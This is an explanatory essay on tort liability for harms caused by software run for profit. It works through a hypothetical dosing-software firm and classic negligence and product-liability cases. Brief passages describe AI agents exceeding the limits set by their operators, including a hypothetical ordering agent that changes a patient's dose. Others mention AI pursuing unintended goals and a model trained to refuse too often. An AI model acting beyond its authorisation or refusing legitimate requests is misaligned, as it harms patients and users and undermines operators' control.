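# Corporate liability for foreseeable and unforeseeable harms caused by software run for profit

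## The question and the legal ideas it rests on

Someone injured by software that a company runs for profit would usually seek compensation under tort law, the part of civil law that lets injured people claim against whoever is legally responsible. Judges built most of tort law around people who were careless in ordinary ways, such as drivers, shipowners and doctors, and they have long been reluctant to hold anyone liable for unexpected harm. In 1850, the English judge Baron Pollock thought that a defendant should not be liable for "consequences which no reasonable man would expect" (Owen, 2009).

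Should a firm that profits from running software pay for the harm the software causes, even when nobody anticipated it? Such firms can often say truthfully that nobody expected what happened, but they keep the revenue while the injured person, who may never have heard of them, is left with the injury.

The question is still open, at least in the United States. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes "Restatements" that organize American judge-made law. In 2024 it announced a project on liability for artificial intelligence. The lead drafter, Mark Geistfeld, explained on the Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* page that courts had not yet decided enough cases to restate, so the Institute is drafting principles instead. The project covers only bodily injury and property damage. It was still in development in May 2026, according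 to *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), the law firm Ballard Spahr's account of an interview with Geistfeld.

### One firm and four accidents

Calder, an invented firm, sells hospitals a subscription to software that sets doses on infusion pumps, the bedside machines that feed drugs and fluids into a patient at a controlled rate. The software runs on Calder's servers. It calculates a rate from a patient's weight, test results and earlier doses and sends it to the pump, and a nurse can override that rate. The software also learns from how patients respond. Calder is the developer, which builds the software, and the hospital is the deployer, which uses it.

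Calder is similar to products on the market. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes Glucommander, which recommends insulin doses from a cloud system run by its maker, Glytec. But Glucommander follows fixed rules and a clinician gives every dose by hand, and neither is true of Calder.

Suppose Calder has four accidents.

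The keystroke accident comes from a known fault that is cheap to fix. Nurses have told Calder that its rate screen sometimes counts one press of the zero key as two. An engineer could fix this in an afternoon, but Calder puts it off until the next quarterly release. Before then, a nurse enters 10 millilitres an hour, the screen registers 100, and the patient stops breathing. Real pumps have had this fault, which the FDA's *Examples of Reported Infusion Pump Problems* lists as "key bounce", with the same jump from 10 to 100. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010) counted about 56,000 reports of adverse events with infusion pumps from 2005 to 2009, from all causes, and listed software defects among the most common types of reported problem.

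The insulin accident comes from a residual risk, a known risk that remains after all reasonable precautions. Calder knows that its insulin calculation goes badly wrong for about one patient in 100,000, whose sensitivity to insulin changes faster than blood tests can show. It has told the hospitals. Halving the error rate would take years and cost more than the subscription earns, and doctors calculating doses by hand do worse. One of these patients falls into a coma. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI systems in general carry residual risk, because with enough use some errors are certain, and each gain in accuracy costs more than the last, until the cost is out of proportion to the benefit.

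In the transfer accident, a foreseen kind of harm happens in an unforeseen way. A nurse pauses a dose of morphine, porters move the patient to another ward, and the wireless connection drops. On reconnecting, the software treats the paused dose as never started and gives the full dose again. Overdose is an obvious risk of a dosing program, but nobody at Calder had pictured that sequence. This accident, too, has a real model. IVTeam's *Smiths Medical recalls Medfusion 3500 and 4000 syringe pumps full alert* reprints a 2021 FDA notice about pumps that could deliver the wrong amount only if someone interrupted a first large dose, primed the pump and then restarted the infusion. The firm had received four complaints, one of them about a serious injury.

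The smell accident is a kind of harm nobody had thought of, and nothing in the recalls above resembles it. The software learns that blood pressure stays steadier when one common drug is given in rapid, tiny pulses. Every pulse is within the limits doctors regard as safe, and patients do better on everything the hospital measures. Months later, several of them find they have permanently lost their sense of smell, through a mechanism medicine had never described.

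### Three places where foreseeability enters

The default rule in tort is negligence, which means liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care against foreseeable risks. *Purging Foreseeability* (Cardi, 2005) sets out five things the injured person must prove in most American states. First, the defendant owed a duty, which is a legal obligation to take care. Second, the defendant breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would. Third, the breach was a factual cause of the harm, which usually means that the harm would not have happened without it. Fourth, the harm falls within the scope of liability, the limit on which consequences a liable party must pay for (the older name is proximate cause). Fifth, there was an injury. The keystroke accident easily meets all five requirements.

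Foreseeability matters to duty, breach and scope of liability, and it does a different job in each.

Duty concerns whether Calder had to take care towards this person at all. According to a Lawfare article on AI developers, a company generally owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, though a contract can sometimes limit the duty. Judges, not juries, decide duty, so a judge who thinks a harm unforeseeable can rule that no duty existed and end the case before a jury hears it. Cardi objects that such judges are really deciding whether the defendant behaved reasonably, which is the jury's job. The Third Restatement, which the Institute adopted in 2010, likewise removes foreseeability from duty and places it in breach (Steenson 2023). But Restatements do not bind courts, and in a state that keeps the older practice, Calder could try to have the smell case dismissed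 at this first step.

Breach depends on whether Calder took enough care, given how likely and severe the foreseeable harm was and how burdensome precautions would have been. Zipursky (2009), in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, points out that the Restatement applies the word "foreseeable" to both likelihood and severity, so the jury judges the risk as it would have looked to a reasonable person beforehand. Calder can therefore be in breach even if it did not foresee the harm, and ignorance is not always an excuse, because reasonable care sometimes includes investigating. If a cheap trial would have revealed the loss of smell, the smell accident looks much more like ordinary carelessness. The loss of smell was an unknown risk in the strict sense only if the knowledge available when Calder released the software could not have revealed it.

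In deciding whether someone was negligent, what matters is foresight of risk in general. Cardi imagines two friends who drink the same amount and pass out at the wheel on the way home. One destroys a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers in a parked car. They owe very different damages, but they were equally negligent because they ran the same risks.

Under negligence, a firm is not liable for a harm just because it foresaw it. Calder foresaw the insulin accident almost perfectly, including its rate. If no reasonable precaution would have prevented the accident, Calder did not breach its duty of care, and the patient in the coma gets no compensation. A rule that made firms liable for every foreseeable harm would go well beyond negligence.

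Scope of liability concerns which consequences of a careless act a defendant is liable for. The standard illustration is a 1961 case known as *The Wagon Mound*, after a ship whose crew let furnace oil leak into Sydney Harbour. According to Cardi, the foreseeable danger was that the oil would congeal on the docks and foul them. Instead, a welder's spark lit a piece of floating cotton, which lit the oil, and the fire burned the plaintiff's dock. The court found the crew careless but did not hold the defendant liable for the fire, because nobody could have foreseen that furnace oil spread on water would burn.

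The Third Restatement limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. Zipursky uses an old example to show that this test differs slightly from foreseeability. A father gives his child a loaded gun, and she drops it on somebody's foot. A child dropping a heavy object is foreseeable, but giving her the gun was wrongful because she might fire it, so the father is not liable for the injured foot.

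Suppose Calder had carelessly skipped its tests of what happens when a pump reconnects. The risk of overdose is what made skipping them careless, so under the Restatement's test the transfer accident falls within the scope of liability, however oddly it happened. Not every court would agree, since Cardi lists an unforeseeable manner of injury among the reasons plaintiffs lose. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the *Journal of Tort Law*, argues that developers of AI agents (systems that act with little human oversight) should not escape liability merely because the harm came about in a novel or obscure way. Even if Calder had been careless about overdoses, the smell accident would fall outside the scope of liability, as the harbour fire did, because loss of smell was not one of the risks that made its conduct careless.

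Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends on how broadly one describes it. The same accident can be described as "loss of smell from pulsed delivery", which nobody foresaw, or as "a drug dose injures a patient", which everybody did. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, notes that the Restatement leaves the level of description to the "judgment and common sense" of whoever decides the facts. She wants courts to describe AI harms broadly, because developers sell their systems knowing that the systems can end up pursuing goals other than the ones people gave them. But a broad enough description makes every harm foreseeable, and then foreseeability no longer limits liability. Cardi mentions a torts professor who tells students that the word might as well be "strawberry shortcake". That goes too far, but the line between the transfer accident and the smell accident does depend a good deal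 on how each is described.

### What is special about software

A firm like Calder sells the same software to every customer, so with enough customers it can predict roughly how many people a rare error will affect. Endocrine News' *Software Company Simplifies Glycemic Management for Clinicians and Pharmacists* reports that more than 300 American hospitals use Glytec's insulin system. If Calder's hospitals treat a million patients a year with insulin, an error that affects one patient in 100,000 will affect about ten of them. Calder cannot predict which ten, but it can budget for them. Some faults affect only some copies of the software. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall LifeShield Infusion Safety Software Suite* (2025) describes a recall that began in November 2025 over a fault that affected only seven customers, who had moved from a particular older version with a particular kind of drug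 file already in place.

That recall also shows how software changes after sale. An upgrade broke the screen on which pharmacists review changes to the pumps' drug settings, which could lead to doses that were too high or too low, and the maker's remedy was another update. The FDA has already approved a plan for future changes to Glucommander's dose calculation, including the tests each change must pass. Unlike a lathe, software that its maker can alter every month has no single moment of release at which to ask what anyone could have known, and the maker can still repair every copy.

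Hospitals often buy software of this sort as a continuing service. EndoTool, a competing insulin program, requires a subscription licence, according to the diabetes educators' association ADCES. This matters because product liability, the liability of makers and sellers for harm caused by a defective product, applies only to products. *Operational Agency* (2026) reports that courts often decline to treat software as a product because, in their view, it supplies only information and recommendations. Injured people then have to rely on negligence.

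Selling a service also makes it harder to separate the developer from the deployer. Calder built the software and still operates it, while the hospital chooses the patients, trains the nurses and decides when to override. Other firms may be involved too, such as the supplier of the underlying AI model or the firm that fitted the software into the hospital's records system. Lior would look for whoever has the most power over what the software does. That is usually the developer early in a technology's life and more often the operator as use spreads. Where several share control, she would make each liable for the whole harm. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) identifies two things courts currently rely on, how much the user controls the output and how much the developer can foresee, and argues that systems whose autonomy shifts as they work weaken both. The European Union's AI Act sets separate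 duties for "providers", roughly the developers, and for deployers.

Finally, some software learns. Herbosch compares a conventional program to a vending machine, because the programmer has specified what each input will produce. A spam filter that trains on examples develops rules that nobody wrote, and its response to a new message can be hard to predict, especially if it goes on learning in use. Scientists advising the United Nations went further in 2026, writing, as Rudaw reported, that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". Herbosch thinks legal writers overstate the unpredictability, since the type of output is generally foreseeable even when the particular output is not. Unpredictability also does not clearly help the firm. Calder did not know that its software would discover pulsing, but when it connected the software to patients, it knew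 that the software would do things nobody had specified.

### Five answers

Almost everyone would have Calder pay for the keystroke accident. Disagreement begins with the other three, and most of it falls into five positions.

1. Calder should pay only if it was negligent, a rule that Ramakrishnan defends, with qualifications, for the developers of the general-purpose models on which other AI products run.
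2. Calder should pay if the software had a defect, meaning a flaw in its manufacture, design or warnings, whether or not anyone was careless.
3. Calder should answer for its software as an employer answers for an employee's wrongs, which lawyers call vicarious liability and which Lior recommends partly because software has no money of its own.
4. Calder should bear all the accident costs characteristic of its operations, careful or not, a view known as enterprise liability and close to what Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, proposes for advanced AI by analogy with dynamite and pet tigers.
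5. Contracts, caps or statutes should limit what Calder pays, for instance through the safe harbours (legal protection for firms that meet set standards) among the proposals in RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

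## Paying only for harm a careful firm would have foreseen

Supporters of a general negligence rule would have Calder pay for the keystroke accident and, if its testing was careless, for the transfer accident. The patient in the coma and the patients who lost their sense of smell would get nothing from Calder. Supporters think a firm should pay for its bad decisions, and that a firm hasn't made a bad decision if it took every precaution worth taking.

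### The Hand formula

The best-known test for whether a precaution is worth taking comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 two men from a tug did a poor job of adjusting the lines that held the barge *Anna C* to a Manhattan pier. Six barges broke loose, and a tanker's propeller knocked a hole in the *Anna C*. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because the bargee, whose job was to look after it, had gone ashore the evening before. The barge sank with its cargo of flour.

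The barge's owner sued, and the court had to decide whether the owner's own lack of care should reduce what it recovered. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is careless if B is less than P times L. Hand put no figures into his formula. He reasoned that somebody was likely to handle the lines carelessly in a crowded wartime harbour, where tugs were moving barges in and out all day. It was therefore fair to require a man aboard during working hours, although "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The owner recovered all of its loss from the collision but only two-thirds of its loss from the sinking.

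Suppose Calder's engineers find a flaw in the dosing software and estimate a 1% chance that it will cause $50 million of injuries. The expected loss is $500,000. Calder is careless if it leaves out a $100,000 fix, but not if the only fix costs $2 million. In the second case, patients injured by the flaw have no claim for carelessness, even though Calder knew about the flaw and could have afforded to remove it.

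Strictly, the cost of a precaution should be compared with the expected harm it would prevent. A patch that only halves the chance of injury saves $250,000 in expected harm, so Calder should pay $100,000 for it but need not pay $300,000. Calder may also have been careless even if it shows that the $2 million fix was too expensive. If a $20,000 warning to nurses would have prevented a fifth of the injuries, it would have saved $100,000 in expected harm, and Calder was careless not to send it.

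### Who can claim, and for what

A careless firm is not liable for all the harm its carelessness causes. Cardozo (1928) gave the classic account of who can claim in *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co*. A man carrying a parcel jumped aboard a moving train and seemed about to fall. One guard reached out to pull him in, another pushed him from behind, and the parcel fell onto the rails. Fireworks inside it exploded, and the shock knocked over scales at the other end of the platform, which hit Helen Palsgraf as she waited for a different train.

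She lost in New York's highest court. Cardozo, writing for the majority, accepted that the guard might have wronged the man with the parcel, but held that he had not wronged her, because nothing about a small package in newspaper suggested danger to someone so far away. "The risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed," he wrote. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought everyone owes care to the world at large, so if an act unreasonably threatens somebody, anyone it injures may sue, provided the injury is not too remote. If one of Calder's overdoses set off an alarm that startled a visitor in the next ward, who fell down the stairs, Cardozo would probably dismiss the visitor's claim at the start, while Andrews would go on to ask how closely the fall was connected with the overdose.

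*The Wagon Mound*, the case of the oil fire in Sydney Harbour, limits what an injured person can claim for. English courts had until then followed the *Polemis* decision of 1921. Stevedores had let a board fall into a ship's hold, where it struck a spark that lit petrol vapour and burned the ship. The Court of Appeal made the charterers pay for the ship, although nobody could have expected the board to cause a spark. Simonds (1961) rejected that rule in the *Wagon Mound* judgment, *Overseas Tankship v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co., Ltd*, on behalf of the Privy Council, the London court that heard the Australian appeal. A careless defendant would now pay only for damage of a kind that a reasonable person should have foreseen. The fire in Sydney was hard to foresee. The wharf's own manager stopped all welding when he saw the oil, but after making inquiries he concluded that furnace oil on open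 water would not burn and sent his men back to work.

The same fire came before the Privy Council again in 1966, when the owners of ships lying at the wharf won a suit of their own (Justia, *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co*). Their evidence showed that a ship's engineer would have known of a slight risk of fire, and stopping the spill would have cost nothing. In Hand's terms, P was tiny but B was close to zero. A firm in Calder's position therefore cannot safely ignore even a remote danger that it could remove for free.

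In the third case, *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh took a tea break, leaving an open manhole under a tent with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in, and a lamp fell down the hole. The paraffin turned to vapour and exploded, and one boy was badly burned. Anybody could foresee that a child playing with a paraffin lamp might burn himself, but nobody would have foreseen the explosion. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the Post Office had to pay because burns were a foreseeable kind of injury. Cardozo had left room for this result in 1928, when he wrote that someone who releases a force known to be destructive is not always excused when it takes "an unexpected path". The transfer accident was also a foreseeable kind of harm that happened in an unforeseeable way.

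But a year after *Hughes* the English Court of Appeal decided *Doughty v Turner* the other way. A worker knocked a lid into a vat of molten chemicals, the lid reacted with the liquid, and a minute or two later the vat erupted and burned a man standing nearby. A burn from the splash would have been foreseeable, but the court treated the eruption as a different kind of accident, so the man lost. He would presumably have won if the judges had described the harm as "burns from hot liquid".

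Cecil Abungu points out in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that people injured by AI agents will describe the risk in general terms to show it was foreseeable, while developers will stress the particular chain of events to show it was not. He argues that courts should accept as foreseeable that agents can injure people through malfunction, misuse or misalignment (pursuing goals their makers did not intend). Developers choose designs that perform well but are hard to interpret, and he thinks it would be unfair to let them profit from unpredictability they chose. He applies this broad description mainly to the question of duty, so that judges do not dismiss cases early, and leaves breach and scope of liability to the facts of each case.

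So it would meet the first requirement in the smell accident without deciding the case. A sensible way to choose how broadly to describe the harm is to ask what a careful firm would have tested for. A firm that starts giving a familiar drug on a new schedule has reason to test for lasting side effects of any kind. If Calder should have run that test and did not, loss of smell looks like the kind of harm the test was for. If no reasonable firm would have run it, the smell accident is as unforeseeable as the harbour fire.

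### Why make carelessness the general rule

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, which is mainly about general-purpose models, gives the fullest recent defence of negligence. One of his arguments is that negligence covers any activity that poses foreseeable risks, whether or not anyone has sold anything. It can therefore apply to a developer that uses a dangerous model only inside the company, or guards it so badly that somebody steals it. Product liability would miss many of those cases.

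He puts more weight on benefits the firm cannot charge for. A developer earns only part of what its software is worth to the public, so if it must pay all the costs, it will hold back things worth having. For example, if a developer had to pay whenever somebody harmed themselves using a model's answer about safe doses of a common medicine, it would train the model to refuse far too often. If it pays only when giving the answer was unjustified, it has no reason to do this.

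Ramakrishnan quotes a reply from the economist Steven Shavell, who would keep strict liability and subsidize the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan answers that even a lavishly subsidized developer would suppress answers that might get it sued. Only a subsidy aimed at particular capabilities in particular circumstances would prevent this, and he thinks that legislatures are unlikely to enact one and that running it would take a great deal of expertise. His answer seems right for a chatbot with millions of uses but is less convincing for Calder, which sells one service to hospitals. Hospitals have good reason to pay for safer dosing, so the price probably reflects more of the benefit.

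He also argues that negligence works better when a disaster would bankrupt the firm. In one example, a developer worth $5 billion could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. Safety programmes costing $10 million, $50 million and $200 million would cut the chance of it from 2% to 1%, 0.5% and 0.1%. Under strict liability the developer can lose no more than its $5 billion, so it does best with the $10 million programme, which leaves a 1% chance of bankruptcy and so an expected loss of another $50 million. If a jury would excuse a firm that ran the $50 million programme, that programme becomes the cheaper choice, because the developer would face no further liability. Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence gives a significant incentive to adopt both of the more expensive programmes, but his figures support this only for the $50 million one. Moving from there to the $200 million programme would remove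 another $800 million of expected harm for $150 million, so the Hand formula requires it. But a developer that considers only its own finances would still rather spend $10 million and risk bankruptcy.

Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, argues against the main alternative, strict liability for all harm done by AI, for three reasons. First, AI activities differ too much for one rule, since an AI-equipped exercise treadmill does not pose the risks of an AI demolition robot. Second, the ordinary rules work better than their critics suppose. Courts have long applied negligence and product liability to new technologies, legislatures can write special statutes for activities that threaten catastrophe, and insurance can fill most of the gaps where nobody has committed a tort. Third, no current theory of tort law could justify one system for people hurt by AI and another for everybody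 else.

The treadmill example is a good objection to strict liability for every product with AI in it, but not to strict liability for the demolition robot alone. *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey 2026) also starts from the variety of AI harms, and concludes that negligence, product liability, strict liability and special legislation should each govern some of them. Henderson's point about two systems is harder to answer. If a tired nurse types the wrong rate into an ordinary pump, the patient has to prove carelessness, and it is not obvious why a patient should be excused from proving it because software chose the rate. A supporter of enterprise liability can avoid this difficulty, though, by making every business pay for its characteristic accidents, whether or not it uses AI.

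### The patients nobody was careless towards

Under a negligence rule, some injured people receive no compensation. The ten or so patients a year harmed by Calder's insulin error bear their own losses, while the system makes everyone else safer.

Weil thinks the problem is worse for advanced AI. In a July 2026 manuscript quoted by Ramakrishnan, he argues that courts in negligence cases examine individual precautions, not the decision to engage in a dangerous activity. He writes that some AI failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent", and that "negligence doctrine has no purchase" on these because no court can name a precaution the developer should have taken. Keith Porcaro argues similarly in Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, comparing AI with blasting, which can throw debris somewhere unexpected however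 careful the crew is.

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the system can itself be the careless act. He cites a 1951 English case about a cricket ball hit out of the ground, in which Lord Reid said that if cricket could not be played there without substantial risk, it should not be played there at all. Pennsylvania's supreme court held in 2014 that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He adds that juries do not hear about marginal precautions. Under California's standard instruction, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. He looked for cases in which an AI developer had defended a model's dangerous behaviour as impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers had all said that they took reasonable precautions.

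He is probably right about the law, at least for software that is too dangerous to release. But Calder's software does better than doctors calculating by hand, so releasing it was the right decision, and the patient in the coma has no negligence claim however broadly the jury thinks. Ramakrishnan says he is mostly concerned with preventing harm and preserving benefits, not with justice between the two parties. Henderson would leave losses like hers to insurance, which helps if she has it. A defender of negligence can fairly add that there would be more comas without Calder's software, and that a patient whose doctor made a reasonable mistake would get nothing either. That leaves the moral question of whether this is fair to her, and the economic question of how much risky activity firms take on when they do not pay for such injuries.

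### Proving carelessness inside opaque software

Even a patient with a good claim may be unable to prove it. Lior notes that AI companies often say they cannot know how an algorithm reached a harmful decision. The patient in the transfer accident would have to show which test Calder should have run and that the test would have caught the fault, but the records are on Calder's servers. If a machine-learned part of the software chose the dose, there may be no faulty line of code for her expert to find.

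Courts have long handled this problem with the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". When a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, the jury may infer that somebody inside was careless without hearing exactly what he did. *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (Casey, 2020) argues that modern machines make such inferences easier because they keep detailed logs of their accidents. Calder's logs would show the paused morphine, the lost connection and the second full dose. They might not show why a learned model produced one dose rather than another, but the inference does not require that.

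Ramakrishnan wants courts to go further and let a jury find for the injured person whenever a model has clearly malfunctioned, with no other evidence of carelessness. A stronger version would make the developer prove it was careful. A medical chatbot clearly malfunctions when it invents plainly false information, but not when it suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong. Calder's tenfold and double overdoses would count as clear malfunctions, but the pulsed doses would not, since every one was within accepted limits. If the insulin error counted as a malfunction, Calder could answer with its evidence that no reasonable precaution would have prevented it.

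Some scholars worry that if courts could easily infer fault, injured people would stop investigating how companies behave. Ramakrishnan doubts it, because investigating could still win them punitive damages. Several suits against OpenAI over users' deaths already allege that the company squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week.

It can also be hard to prove that the software caused the injury. The insulin patient was already ill, and her blood sugar might have crashed anyway. Herbosch compares this with medical malpractice, where courts have long had to decide cases without knowing whether better treatment would have saved the patient. He thinks the solutions courts use there will work for AI too.

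Disclosure would help with both problems. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) proposes that developers of the most advanced models keep comprehensive safety documentation, and draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that openness reduces the liability of responsible firms. Ramakrishnan is less hopeful. A firm that investigates a risk creates evidence that it knew about the risk, so the threat of a lawsuit discourages firms from investigating. He thinks tort law cannot solve this by itself and that regulators have to require the investigation. California and New York have taken a first step with statutes requiring developers of the most advanced models to disclose their safety protocols, though neither would cover Calder, which makes dosing software.

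Legislatures could also fix the standard of care in advance. Rachum-Twaig proposes in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway* (2020) that makers and operators of AI-based robots should have to monitor them, build in emergency brakes, and keep supporting and patching them. A firm that failed to do so would be presumed negligent, while a firm that complied would face only the ordinary rules. Under such a statute, the case of the nurse's tenfold overdose would be easy to decide, because Calder knew that the zero key was registering twice and had not sent out the patch. But fixed standards cover only the dangers their drafters thought of, so they would do little about the smell accident.

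California has taken a smaller step with a statute that stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, which is the argument Calder would want to make.

### Agents that reasonable care may not contain

Negligence law assumes that a firm can take sensible steps to address a risk. In 2026 lawyers began to ask whether that assumption holds for AI agents, after a series of incidents in which agents exceeded the limits their operators had set. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties.

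Taken literally, that condition is too easy to meet, because reasonable care does not eliminate the risk from surgery or trucks either, and negligence governs both. The more serious worry is that a large risk might remain after every known precaution. A court would then have to ask whether the firm should have been running the agent at all, and the dispute between Weil and Ramakrishnan is essentially about whether courts would do so. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, expects jurors to be hard on firms. They may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence that the safeguards were inadequate, so he advises companies to document their controls.

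*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes sorting the cases by factors tort law already uses: how much control the firm kept, what it authorized the agent to do, who relied on the agent, what was foreseeable, and how far the agent strayed from its task. Suppose a hospital tells an agent to reorder morphine and the agent changes a patient's dose instead. The hospital never authorized the change, but a firm that gave an ordering agent access to the pumps kept too little control. A careful firm could have foreseen the danger without predicting the particular mistake.

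Foreseeability is likely to matter less in these cases as time passes. Every publicized incident makes it harder for the next firm to say that nobody expected an agent to overstep, so the argument shifts to what the firm should have done about the risk. The Hand formula is hard to apply to that question without data. Harbour workers in 1944 had some idea how often barges broke loose and what they hit, but nobody has a good estimate of the probability or size of the harm from a new kind of agent, and a jury would have to guess at both. A firm that never tried to estimate them would struggle to argue that it had weighed them.

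## Product liability and risks unknown at the time of sale

In a product liability case, the injured person has to show what was wrong with the product, rather than what the firm did wrong, as in a negligence case. The seller is liable for harm caused by a defect even if it was careful, but owes nothing if the product had no defect, however badly it hurt her. This rule would make a lawsuit over the keystroke accident easier to win, and probably one over the transfer accident too. Whether it would help the patients who lost their sense of smell depends on whether sellers are liable for dangers nobody could have discovered, a question American courts disagreed about in the 1980s and 1990s.

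### An exploding bottle

Gladys Escola, a waitress in California, was putting bottles of Coca-Cola into a refrigerator when one exploded in her hand and cut through nerves and muscles. Another employee threw the pieces away, so she could not point to a specific mistake. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944), a majority of the California Supreme Court let her win through *res ipsa loquitur*, which lets a court infer carelessness from the accident itself. The glass manufacturer tested about one bottle in 600 at more than nine times the normal pressure, and an engineer called the tests "pretty near" infallible. The bottling company refilled used bottles without repeating the tests. The majority concluded that bottles would not ordinarily explode if everybody had taken care.

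Justice Roger Traynor agreed that she should win but thought courts should openly adopt strict liability. The company had offered evidence of considerable care, and the jury could simply disregard it, so in his view the court was already applying strict liability under another name. A manufacturer, he wrote, "can anticipate some hazards and guard against the recurrence of others", which the public cannot do. It can also insure against injuries and spread the cost over all its customers, while a single injury may ruin the person who suffers it. Traynor also observed that manufacturing processes were often secret and beyond the public's understanding, a point that a Lawfare article takes up in connection with AI.

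Some of these reasons do not depend on foresight. A firm cannot guard against a danger that nobody knows about, but if it has to pay for the first injury, it has reason to prevent others.

In 1963 Traynor persuaded the rest of his court, and in 1965 the American Law Institute put a similar rule into section 402A of its Second Restatement. Most states adopted that section in some form. It makes a business that sells a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user liable for the physical harm the product causes, even if the business "has exercised all possible care".

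The Institute's official comments narrowed this strict rule. Comment k covers products that nobody can make safe, such as the rabies vaccine of the time. The vaccine often had very serious side effects, but rabies was always fatal, so a properly made vaccine with a proper warning was not defective. Under comment j, a seller must warn of a hidden danger only if it knew or should have discovered the danger through "reasonable, developed human skill and foresight". Foreseeability was therefore part of the strict rule from the beginning, at least for warnings.

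Calder's insulin error resembles the vaccine, since it was a known risk that Calder had disclosed and could not reasonably remove. The patient in the coma would probably lose under section 402A, as she would in negligence. Under older warranty law, people with rare sensitivities could sometimes recover. The New Jersey Supreme Court recalled in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984) that the state's courts had made sellers pay for allergic reactions to a hat band and a lipstick, although only a small proportion of customers would have reacted. Calder's warning to the hospitals would weaken a similar claim by the patient.

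### Three kinds of defect

The Institute's Third Restatement on product liability, published in 1998, divides defects into three kinds. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, as a cracked bottle does, and the seller is liable however careful it was. A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks, and leaving that design out made the product not reasonably safe. It has a warning defect if the same is true of reasonable instructions or warnings. Only the definitions of design and warning defects use the word "foreseeable".

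A corrupted installation would be a manufacturing defect, like a cracked bottle. But copies of a program are normally identical, so most flaws are in every copy, and the injured person usually has to challenge the design or the warnings. The rule for those claims is close to negligence. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, opens with its author's correction of his earlier claim that strict liability covers design defects. He explains that the Third Restatement replaced strict liability for such defects with a comparison of risk and utility.

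Some states had made that change long before 1998. By 1978 New Jersey was using a test from the law dean John Wade, in which the court assumes that the manufacturer knew about the danger and then considers whether selling the product would have been negligent. The test differs from negligence only in that the manufacturer cannot plead ignorance.

Under this test Calder would lose the transfer accident. If its engineers had known that a reconnecting pump would repeat a paused dose, they would have made the software remember the pause, and the patient would not have to show which test the engineers had skipped. The result in the smell accident depends on how much knowledge the jury must assume Calder had. Calder loses if the jury must assume it knew that tiny pulses destroy the sense of smell, because no sensible firm would have allowed the pulses without at least a warning. Calder wins if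 the jury may assume only what somebody could have known at the time.

### Dangers nobody could have discovered

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously rejected the defence that nobody could have known about a product's danger, given the science of the time. American lawyers call this the state-of-the-art defence, and Europeans call it the development risk defence. The plaintiffs were pipefitters, power company workers and others, or their widows, who blamed asbestos for scarred lungs and cancer. Some of the exposure went back to the 1930s. The manufacturers said that until the 1960s doctors thought asbestos endangered only textile mill workers, who breathed far more of the dust. A judge in Texas had already traced the industry's knowledge to the mid-1930s, but the New Jersey court assumed for its ruling that the manufacturers were right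 about the history.

The court's main reason was that strict liability concerns the product. Asbestos without a warning was unsafe regardless of what anyone knew, so it did not matter whether the manufacturers' ignorance was excusable. The court borrowed the torts scholar Page Keeton's argument that, since strict liability makes a firm pay for a risk that only a genius could have discovered, the firm should also pay for an equally serious risk that nobody could have discovered.

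The manufacturers objected that a firm cannot include the cost of an unpredicted hazard in its price, so the cost would end up in everybody's insurance premiums. The court saw some truth in this but preferred spreading the loss among everyone who makes and buys goods to leaving it with the sick workers. It also reasoned that knowledge about a product depends partly on how much the industry spends on research, and that firms which must pay for undiscovered dangers will look harder for them. The judges also wanted to spare juries from hearing experts speculate about what scientists could have learned decades earlier from tests nobody ran.

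The research argument is stronger for Calder than it was for asbestos. Any university could study asbestos dust, but only Calder and its hospitals have the logs that show the software pulsing drugs, so what anyone could know about pulsing depends largely on what Calder and the hospitals chose to investigate. But the argument supports liability only for dangers that better research would have found. Holding Calder liable for a danger that no affordable research would have revealed requires one of the court's other reasons, either that judges cannot reliably distinguish these dangers from discoverable ones or that the patients should not bear the loss in any case.

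Many commentators, including Wade, attacked the decision. According to Schachtman Law's *Tort Law's Sleight of Hand*, which also criticizes it, one asbestos victim's lawyers later gave up the benefit of the rule to seek punitive damages for negligence. The jury heard the historical evidence and found for the manufacturer. One verdict is little evidence about the industry as a whole, but it shows that the rule could decide who won.

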